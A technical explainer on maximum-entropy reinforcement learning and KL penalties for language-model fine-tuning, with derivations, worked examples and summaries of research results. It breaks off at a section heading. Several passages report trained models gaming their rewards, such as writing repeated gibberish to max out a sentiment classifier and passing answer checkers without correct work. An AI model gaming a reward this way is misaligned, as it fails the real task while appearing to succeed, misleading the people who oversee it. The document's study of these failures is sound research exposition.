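# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for language models: entropy bonuses, KL penalties and their token-level form

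## Background: language models as policies, and why their training is regularised

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the system for keeping its choices random. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. They usually add another term, the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the one this later training started with. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both the bonus and the penalty are regularisers, terms that developers add to an objective because maximising the reward alone tends to go wrong.

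*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training after pretraining into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning towards what people like, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers first used the KL penalty in preference fine-tuning, then kept it for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

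A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt together with the tokens written so far is the prefix. For any prefix the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step until an end marker or a length limit produces the response. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

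$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is why quantities built from log-probabilities, as both regularisers are, split into one contribution per token.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The policy, meaning the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, is the language model itself. Appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, whereas the same push of a walking robot's leg can have different results. All the randomness therefore comes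 from the policy. The reward is usually zero after every intermediate token, with a single number given for the finished response. Because responses are finite, developers commonly don't discount later rewards.

A single reward at the end of a response gives the model little information to learn from. If a thousand-token solution earns a zero, the reward doesn't show which token introduced the error. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, that many implementations skip the token level and treat the whole response as one action. The product above connects the token-level and whole-response views.

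### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that at some prefix only "yes" and "no" can follow. With probabilities of 0.5 each the entropy is 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes allow. With 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.325, and with certainty it is zero. This is the token entropy at that prefix. The sequence entropy is the same measure for the distribution over whole responses, and it equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over the responses the policy writes.

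KL divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the policy $\pi$ gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model that the penalty measures departure from, gives them 0.5 each. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.368$ nats. Swapping the arguments gives about 0.511 nats.

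The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights of the average. Suppose the policy never produces "no". $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ rises only to 0.693, since outcomes the policy never produces have zero weight. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ becomes infinite, since half of the reference's samples are now impossible under the policy. The standard penalty in language-model training is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the reverse KL; $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward KL. The reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for producing text to which the reference gives almost no probability. It penalises a policy much more mildly for producing only one of the reference's usual kinds of response. It is also practical because it is an average over text generated by the policy, which training samples anyway. Summing over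 all possible responses is infeasible, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), so in practice the penalty is estimated from samples.

When the reference is uniform, the KL divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's entropy, which in the example is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a penalty for diverging from the uniform distribution.

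### From reward to update

Most reinforcement learning on language models climbs the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $J$ is the expected reward, and the advantage $A_t$ is how much better the outcome is after token $y_t$ than the policy's average outcome from that prefix. Each update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantage.

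The reward comes from one of two kinds of source. The first is a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four candidate texts at a time, asked for the best, and trained a network to score the chosen text above the others. They had at most 60,000 such labels against two million sampled texts per training run, so the network had to score almost all of the texts without a human label. Its scores are approximate, and they are least reliable on text unlike its training data.

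A verifiable reward comes from a checking program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the existing objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For mathematics, the program may extract the final answer from a marked box and compare it with the known one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists unit tests for code, proof checkers, database lookups and the results of games. It argues that this removes the errors of a reward model, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being right. That failure can be a large one, because a thin set of unit tests is a proxy for working code, much as a reward model is a proxy for human approval. A program that checks only final answers also gives no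 credit for readable reasoning.

Most current work uses one of two algorithms to turn these rewards into updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced the first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value at sampling time. The baseline for the advantage comes from a value model, another network that predicts the remaining reward from each state.

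Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value model, which according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage from the group's rewards, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when most of the others are wrong.

PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), PPO applies it at each token, while GRPO adds it as a separate term. The PPO paper contains another KL term that is easy to confuse with this one. It measures the distance from the policy before the latest update, with that old policy as the first argument, and limits the size of a single step. Because the old policy changes as training proceeds, this term does not keep the model near its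 starting point. Schulman and colleagues also found it less effective than clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped version reached a normalised score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version with a KL penalty and −0.39 for a version with neither.

### Entropy in control, KL in sequence models

Entropy entered this line of work as a way to resolve ambiguity. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer taxi drivers' preferences from their routes, using data that covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh cabs. This inference is ill-posed because many reward functions, even one that is zero everywhere, make the same routes optimal, and many distributions over routes match the observed averages. They chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those the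 data require. Under it, routes with equal reward are equally probable, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

In one example from that paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that spreads probability over whole routes gives each a third, whereas one that spreads it over the choices at each junction, based only on the best reward still attainable, gives the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each. The same problem arises with responses that share their opening tokens, so a token-by-token method has to account for the number of good continuations after each token to give equally good responses equal probability. The whole-route model also predicted held-out taxi trips slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance driven against 77.3% for the junction model, a difference the paper reports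 as significant.

Later work on control took the reward as given and used entropy to shape the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a deterministic optimum whenever the system can observe its full state, so any randomness in it is a temporary aid. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wrote randomness into the goal by maximising

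$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_t+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ the state, and $\alpha$ the entropy coefficient, the price of entropy in units of reward. Their method, soft Q-learning, aims at a policy that knows all the ways of doing a task. Such a policy explores better where several solutions compete, and it makes a better start for later specialisation: a robot that has learned every way of moving forward can afterwards learn to run or to bound. They also stressed a distinction that resurfaces with language models. A method can favour randomness at the current step only, or it can count future entropy as part of what an action is worth and steer towards states that leave many options open. Their objective does the latter.

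The following year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, used the same objective to address two practical problems with deep reinforcement learning, which needs many samples and is sensitive to hyperparameter settings. Their algorithm needs fewer samples because it reuses old experience, and they credited the entropy term with stability and wider exploration. In PPO, by contrast, the entropy bonus was optional, added "to ensure sufficient exploration", and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their robot comparisons.

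A preference for uniformly random actions is a tolerable default for a robot arm but a poor one for text, because tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of fifty thousand are noise. KL control, an older branch of control theory, replaces the uniform default with a chosen prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of melody while penalising its reverse KL divergence from the frozen one. They added the penalty because their reward was incomplete. Earlier methods used the data only to initialise the model and let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned. That is harmless if the reward describes the whole task, but no set of rules describes good music. The penalty also includes an entropy bonus. It subtracts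 $\log\pi$ from the reward and adds the logarithm of the prior's probability, and the average of $-\log\pi$ under the policy is the policy's entropy.

The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. A version trained with the music rules alone drifted until its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original model, which is no better than chance with 38 possible actions. A second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, was less successful. The model collected reward by repeating a single nitrogen symbol or by writing long chains of carbon, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties by hand. Long carbon chains were probable enough under the prior that the KL term did not prevent them.

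Ziegler and colleagues carried the penalty over to a pretrained language model and a learned reward. They reduced the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ in proportion to how much likelier the response had become since the start of training, so that each response earned

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

with $\beta$ as the KL coefficient, and gave three reasons for the added term. It acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. And in their style tasks it formed part of the task itself, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid and the penalty had to secure coherence. For the cheerful continuations, 24 tokens long, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats. At that distance a continuation from the trained model is, in geometric average, some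 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the original. Labellers preferred the result to the original model's text 88% of the time.

They also trained without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy reached a score equivalent to 99.97% certainty of positive sentiment by writing the same string of gibberish after every prompt. With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, it reached the same score with gibberish in a more varied order. In another run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The penalty kept the English fluent but did not affect which content the reward favoured.

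In recent work, Shah and colleagues give similar reasons for the KL term, which are to prevent drift away from natural language, over-optimisation of the reward, and the loss of abilities the model had before. A reward model may be valid only near its training data, whereas a checking program applies the same test to any text, however far from the reference. Using a checking program therefore removes most of the worry about validity, but drift and forgetting remain concerns.

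## The combined objective and the distribution it asks for

For a prompt $x$, training with both regularisers maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)),$$

where $y$ is a whole response, so $H$ is the sequence entropy. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that moves 10 nats from the reference has to gain one unit of reward to break even. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used this combination on two models built from Llama-3.1-8B. One learned to slip errors into correct steps of mathematical solutions and the other learned to spot them, and the two regularisers were meant to keep the contest from cycling or diverging.

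If $\pi$ can be any distribution over responses, $J$ has a unique maximizer, called the target distribution. A neural network can only approximate it, but the formula for the target shows what each coefficient does.

### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

Writing out the logarithm of the ratio splits the KL penalty in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

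The last term, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy between policy and reference. Putting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]+(\alpha+\beta)\,H(\pi).$$

A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ therefore already contains an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$. An explicit bonus of weight $\alpha$ adds to it, giving a temperature of $\tau=\alpha+\beta$. The rest of the penalty adds $\beta$ times the response's log-probability under the reference to the reward. A response with probability 0.1 under the reference has a log-probability of −2.3, so at $\beta=0.1$ this term lowers its reward by 0.23. On its own, the term would favour a policy with no variety, one that always wrote the reference's most likely response.

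In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interpret the extra reward as one the reference policy was already optimising. Suppose the reference is the optimum for some unknown reward under an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$. Then $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals that reward up to a constant, and training with a KL penalty maximises the old reward plus the new one. For a language model, the old reward would be whatever reward makes human text likely. Over whole responses, this interpretation is always possible, because any distribution that gives every response nonzero probability is the optimum for some reward. Its usefulness depends on whether the implied reward describes anything of interest.

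The entropy and log-reference terms need not have equal weights if they do different jobs. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to keep an old skill while learning an added requirement. They gave the log-reference term a larger weight than it has in the ordinary KL penalty. On a four-legged "ant", the total reward was 5,568, compared with 4,019 with equal weights, though both figures varied widely between episodes. On a running "cheetah", the two versions scored nearly the same. On a one-legged hopper, the version with the larger weight scored 4,401, compared with 3,864 for equal weights, but both scored below the starting policy's 5,134.

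### Deriving the optimum

Fix the prompt and drop it from the notation. The probabilities must sum to one, so the Lagrangian, which attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_y\pi(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\tau\log\pi(y)\big]+\lambda\Big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\tau\log\pi(y)-\tau+\lambda=0,$$

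and solving for the log-probability,

$$\log\pi(y)=\frac{\beta}{\tau}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\tau}+\frac{\lambda-\tau}{\tau}.$$

The final fraction is the same for every response, so it only sets the scale. Exponentiating and normalising gives the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\tau}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the unnormalised weights over all responses. This is the only maximum when $\tau$ is positive, because the reward and log-reference terms are linear in $\pi$ and the entropy is strictly concave.

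Computing $Z$ is infeasible, but it cancels when one compares two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[r(y)-r(y')+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\Big].$$

The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ appears only in the denominator. With $\beta$ held fixed, adding $\alpha$ divides both the gap in reward and the gap in reference log-probability by a larger number, which raises the temperature and flattens the reference. This is equivalent to raising the KL-only optimum to the power $\beta/\tau$ and renormalising. When $\alpha=\beta$, the power is one half, so two responses with odds of 100 to 1 under the KL-only optimum have odds of 10 to 1 under the combined optimum.

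This operation keeps responses in the same order of probability, but it can move most of the probability to unlikely ones. Suppose one response has probability 0.5 and ten thousand others share the remaining half equally. After taking square roots and renormalising, the first response is still the most likely, but its probability falls to about 1%. This matters in practice because language has a very large number of mediocre responses for each good one.

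With $\alpha=0$, the exponent on the reference is one and the target is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this case in the same way and calls the result an exponential tilt of the base policy. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the target, whatever its reward.

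When $\beta=0$, the reference drops out and the target is $\exp(r/\alpha)/Z$, so responses with equal reward are equally likely. This is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) both treat it as KL regularisation towards a uniform reference.

For text, this limit is a bad target. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $e^{2165}$ strings of 200 tokens. If a checker reads only the final answer, a page of noise that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a proof, and such pages vastly outnumber proofs. Even if the checker accepted exactly one string, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.0005 for that string to be more probable than all the others combined. Longer strings also outnumber shorter ones, so the bonus can affect length.

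When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the combined objective has a different optimum from a pure KL penalty, even if every response earns the same reward. In that case the KL-only optimum is the reference itself, but with $\alpha=\beta$ the combined optimum for a reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, note that once the entropy part of the KL has its own weight, the regulariser is no longer a divergence, because it is not zero when the two distributions are equal.

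*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) is an early use of both terms that shows how a separate entropy bonus can help. It trains a policy for each of several tasks, along with a shared policy that is learned from them and serves as their reference. A reference that changes during training weakens the KL penalty. With a single task, the shared policy can copy the task policy, so the penalty falls to zero and nothing prevents the policy from becoming deterministic. The entropy bonus keeps the policy random even then, because it does not depend on the reference. In Distral's optimum, too, the reference has an exponent of at most one, which Teh and colleagues describe as softening the effect of the prior.

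### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, so the most probable answer is wrong. Take $\tau=0.5$, which makes $\exp(1/\tau)=e^2\approx 7.39$. With the KL penalty alone, the unnormalised weights are 0.6, 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.217 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739. Dividing them by their sum, 3.556, gives the second row of the table.

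| | Wrong answer | Common right answer | Rare right answer | Ratio of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3 |
| $\alpha=0,\ \beta=0.5$ | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 3 |
| $\alpha=0.25,\ \beta=0.25$ | 0.108 | 0.565 | 0.326 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| $\alpha=0.5,\ \beta=0$ | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 1 |
| $\alpha=0.5,\ \beta=0.5$ | 0.248 | 0.477 | 0.275 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The three middle rows have the same temperature and differ only in how much of it comes from the KL penalty. As that share falls, the ratio between the probabilities of the two right answers goes from 3 to √3 to 1. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio would stay at 3 for any $\beta$, which affects the variety of a trained model's correct answers.

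The wrong answer also becomes rarer down these three rows, but only because the reference gave it a high probability. Flattening the reference removes its correct preferences as well as its mistaken ones. If the reference had given the wrong answer 0.1 and the right ones 0.6 and 0.3, the same change from KL penalty to entropy bonus would have raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.015 to 0.063.

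The last row adds the bonus without reducing $\beta$, which raises the temperature to 1. The probabilities of the right answers move closer together, as before, but the reward now counts for half as much, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.169 to 0.248. Comparisons between runs with and without an entropy bonus usually leave $\beta$ unchanged too, so they mix the two effects.

### Maximising the objective as approaching the target

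The formula for $\pi^*$ also gives the value of every other policy. Taking its logarithm and rearranging,

$$r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\tau\log\pi^*(y)+\tau\log Z.$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\tau\sum_y\pi(y)\big[\log\pi^*(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]+\tau\log Z=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, which gives a second proof that $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives this proof for the KL penalty alone. For step-by-step decisions, Do and colleagues prove that a policy's soft value, meaning its future reward net of regularisation, falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times the discounted sum of the policy's divergences from the optimal policy at the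 states it visits.

In the example with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, the highest possible value of the objective is $0.5\log 3.556\approx 0.634$. The reference policy scores 0.4, its average reward. A policy that always gives the common right answer earns the full reward of 1, but its KL penalty is $0.5\log(1/0.3)\approx 0.602$, so it scores 0.398, slightly less than the reference policy.

The divergence from $\pi^*$, like the penalty, has the policy as its first argument. If a network cannot represent the target exactly, missing part of it therefore tends to raise the divergence less than putting probability where the target has very little. This tendency has limits. When Omura and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two by minimising the reverse KL, the curve spread over both peaks and the valley between them. It settled on one peak only after they reduced the weight of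 the entropy term, to 0.6 of its usual value in the case they plot.

### The Bayesian reading

Without a penalty, reward is greatest when the model writes only the highest-scoring text, so the optimum is a single response or any mixture of responses tied for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and from a flawed reward. Neither perfect exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent it, and even with such a reward, one would not want a language model that could write only one thing.

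With $\alpha=0$ the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood of the evidence, and the target is the posterior. To make this exact, they introduce a yes-or-no event $O$ whose probability given a response is $\exp(r(y))$, taking the reward to be never positive so that this is a valid probability. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at $\beta=1$ is the original model conditioned on being inoffensive. The logarithm of the total probability of $O$ is hard to compute, but it has a lower bound,

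$$\log p(O=1)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the bound is the training objective with $\beta=1$. Maximising such a bound is the standard technique of variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest distribution from a manageable family.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged, so bounded rewards can always be shifted to meet the sign condition. In the three-answer example, subtracting 1 gives likelihoods of 0.135, 1 and 1 at $\beta=0.5$. Multiplying them by the prior and normalizing gives (0.169, 0.623, 0.208) again. Lowering $\beta$ is like counting the same evidence more than once. At $\beta=0.1$, each response's score counts ten times, compared with once at $\beta=1$. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, the target approaches the reference conditioned on being correct as $\beta$ goes to zero.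 An entropy bonus fits this scheme less neatly because it gives the reference an exponent below one, which makes the prior a flattened version of the reference.

The main advantage is that choosing a target distribution and approximating it become separate problems. A model can behave badly because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it, and these faults need different fixes. The target can also be reached without reinforcement learning. For a hard rule such as never cursing, one can sample from the original model and discard any text that breaks the rule, which leaves all other text in its original proportions. Korbak and colleagues also cite a method that minimises the forward KL to the target and obtains comparable results. From this they argue that the usual recipe succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward, and that reinforcement learning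 is a poor framework for the task.

That conclusion depends partly on how the problem is described. The identity above shows that both accounts have the same objective and optimum, and so the same gradient. A reward model's errors enter the posterior as faulty evidence, and a small $\beta$ gives that evidence more weight. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little help in choosing hyperparameters such as $\beta$. They also say it does not yet explain why, in experiments with human feedback, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

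The KL penalty has been credited with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, but whether it does depends on $\beta$. If the responses' scores all differ, even slightly, the posterior collapses onto the highest-scoring response as $\beta$ approaches zero.

### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute a loss of diversity to the same penalty. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If 80% of raters prefer $y$, the fitted reward gap is $\log 4$. At $\beta=0.1$, the upper end of the range they report as typical, the optimal policy multiplies that gap by ten. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy therefore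 favors $y$ by $4^{10}$ to one, or about a million to one, even though raters favored it by only four to one.

The low temperature causes the amplification. A KL penalty with $\beta=1$ would reproduce the four-to-one split, but it would also hold the model much closer to the reference, because the single coefficient sets both the temperature and the strength of the pull toward the reference. Soft Preference Learning separates the two by weighting the entropy by $\tau$ (written $\alpha$ in the paper) and the cross-entropy by $\beta$. At $\tau=1$, the target matches the raters' proportions, apart from the remaining influence of the reference.

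They apply the idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model makes $Z$ cancel. Training then maximises the average, over pairs in which raters preferred $y$, of

$$\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big).$$

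Setting $\tau=\beta$ gives ordinary DPO. The ratio $\tau/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses, whereas the usual sampling temperature rescales the next-token distribution separately at each prefix.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 chat prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six. DPO at a sampling temperature of 1.4 degenerated into strings of non-words, while the Soft Preference Learning model at $\tau/\beta=2$ remained mostly coherent. On multiple-choice questions, DPO left the model more overconfident than before preference training. Raising $\tau/\beta$ reduced its calibration error below the original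 level, with similar accuracy.

The results on mathematics are less uniform. The evaluation used 128 sampled solutions for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. A problem counted as solved if any of its solutions was correct.

| Problems solved within 128 samples | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, $\tau/\beta=1.1$ | Soft Preference Learning, $\tau/\beta=1.2$ |
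|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, easy | 92.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 86.1% |

The gains are confined to hard problems, and a different setting works better on each dataset. With a single sample, plain DPO was ahead in every case, by a wide margin on easy problems and a negligible one on hard ones. The arithmetic of repeated sampling explains much of this. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% lifts the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 72% to 92%, while lowering $p$ from 30% to 20% barely changes it.

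The advantage also shrank when Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. With min-p, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. In practice they prefer a $\tau$ well below 1. Raters in their chat dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be noise, which a low temperature suppresses.

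Omura and colleagues introduced the same split but mostly used a negative entropy weight. Setting $\tau$ below $\beta$ makes $\alpha$ negative and the target sharper than the KL-only optimum. They fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on a public preference dataset with three random seeds. With $\tau/\beta=0.9$, average accuracy rose from 26.4% to 28.8% on GSM8K, within the variation between seeds, and from 59.6% to 60.9% on instruction-following tasks. The measured entropy of the output fell from 1.32 to 1.11 at this setting and rose to 1.72 at $\tau/\beta=1.2$, as the formula predicts.

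On GSM8K, Omura and colleagues found that a lower entropy weight also helped when a problem counted as solved if any of many samples was correct. This seems to conflict with the gains that Slocum and colleagues found from a higher weight, but the experiments differed. Omura and colleagues used the whole test set, tried several sampling temperatures for each model, and kept the original training recipe, whose $\beta$ of 0.01 is a tenth of the value in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. On programming problems their result reversed, and $\tau/\beta=1.1$ did best with more than 100 samples. They suggest training first with equal weights and then varying the sampling temperature. They would then lower the entropy weight if accuracy improves at temperatures below 1, and raise it if accuracy worsens.

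## Rewriting the objective token by token

The target distribution gives a probability to every complete response, but a language model outputs probabilities only for the next token. Training the model towards the target therefore requires knowing the next-token probabilities that the target implies at each prefix. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the combined objective has an exact token-level form, and its optimum follows from a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the response.

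### The chain rule for KL and entropy

Write $s_t$ for the prefix before token $y_t$. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

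The second step holds each prefix fixed and averages over the next token alone, which turns the log-ratio into a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. The same step applied to $-\log\pi$ turns sequence entropy into an expected sum of token entropies. The combined objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)+\sum_t\Big(\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

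*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that treating the whole response as one action and treating each token as an action give the same training problem, if the objective applies the KL penalty at each token.

The average in these sums is over prefixes sampled from the policy, so changing the probability of an early token changes which later terms enter the sum. A token can add no penalty at its own position and still lead to a large total penalty, if it leads to prefixes where the policy must move far from the reference to get the reward.

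### The soft Bellman equation

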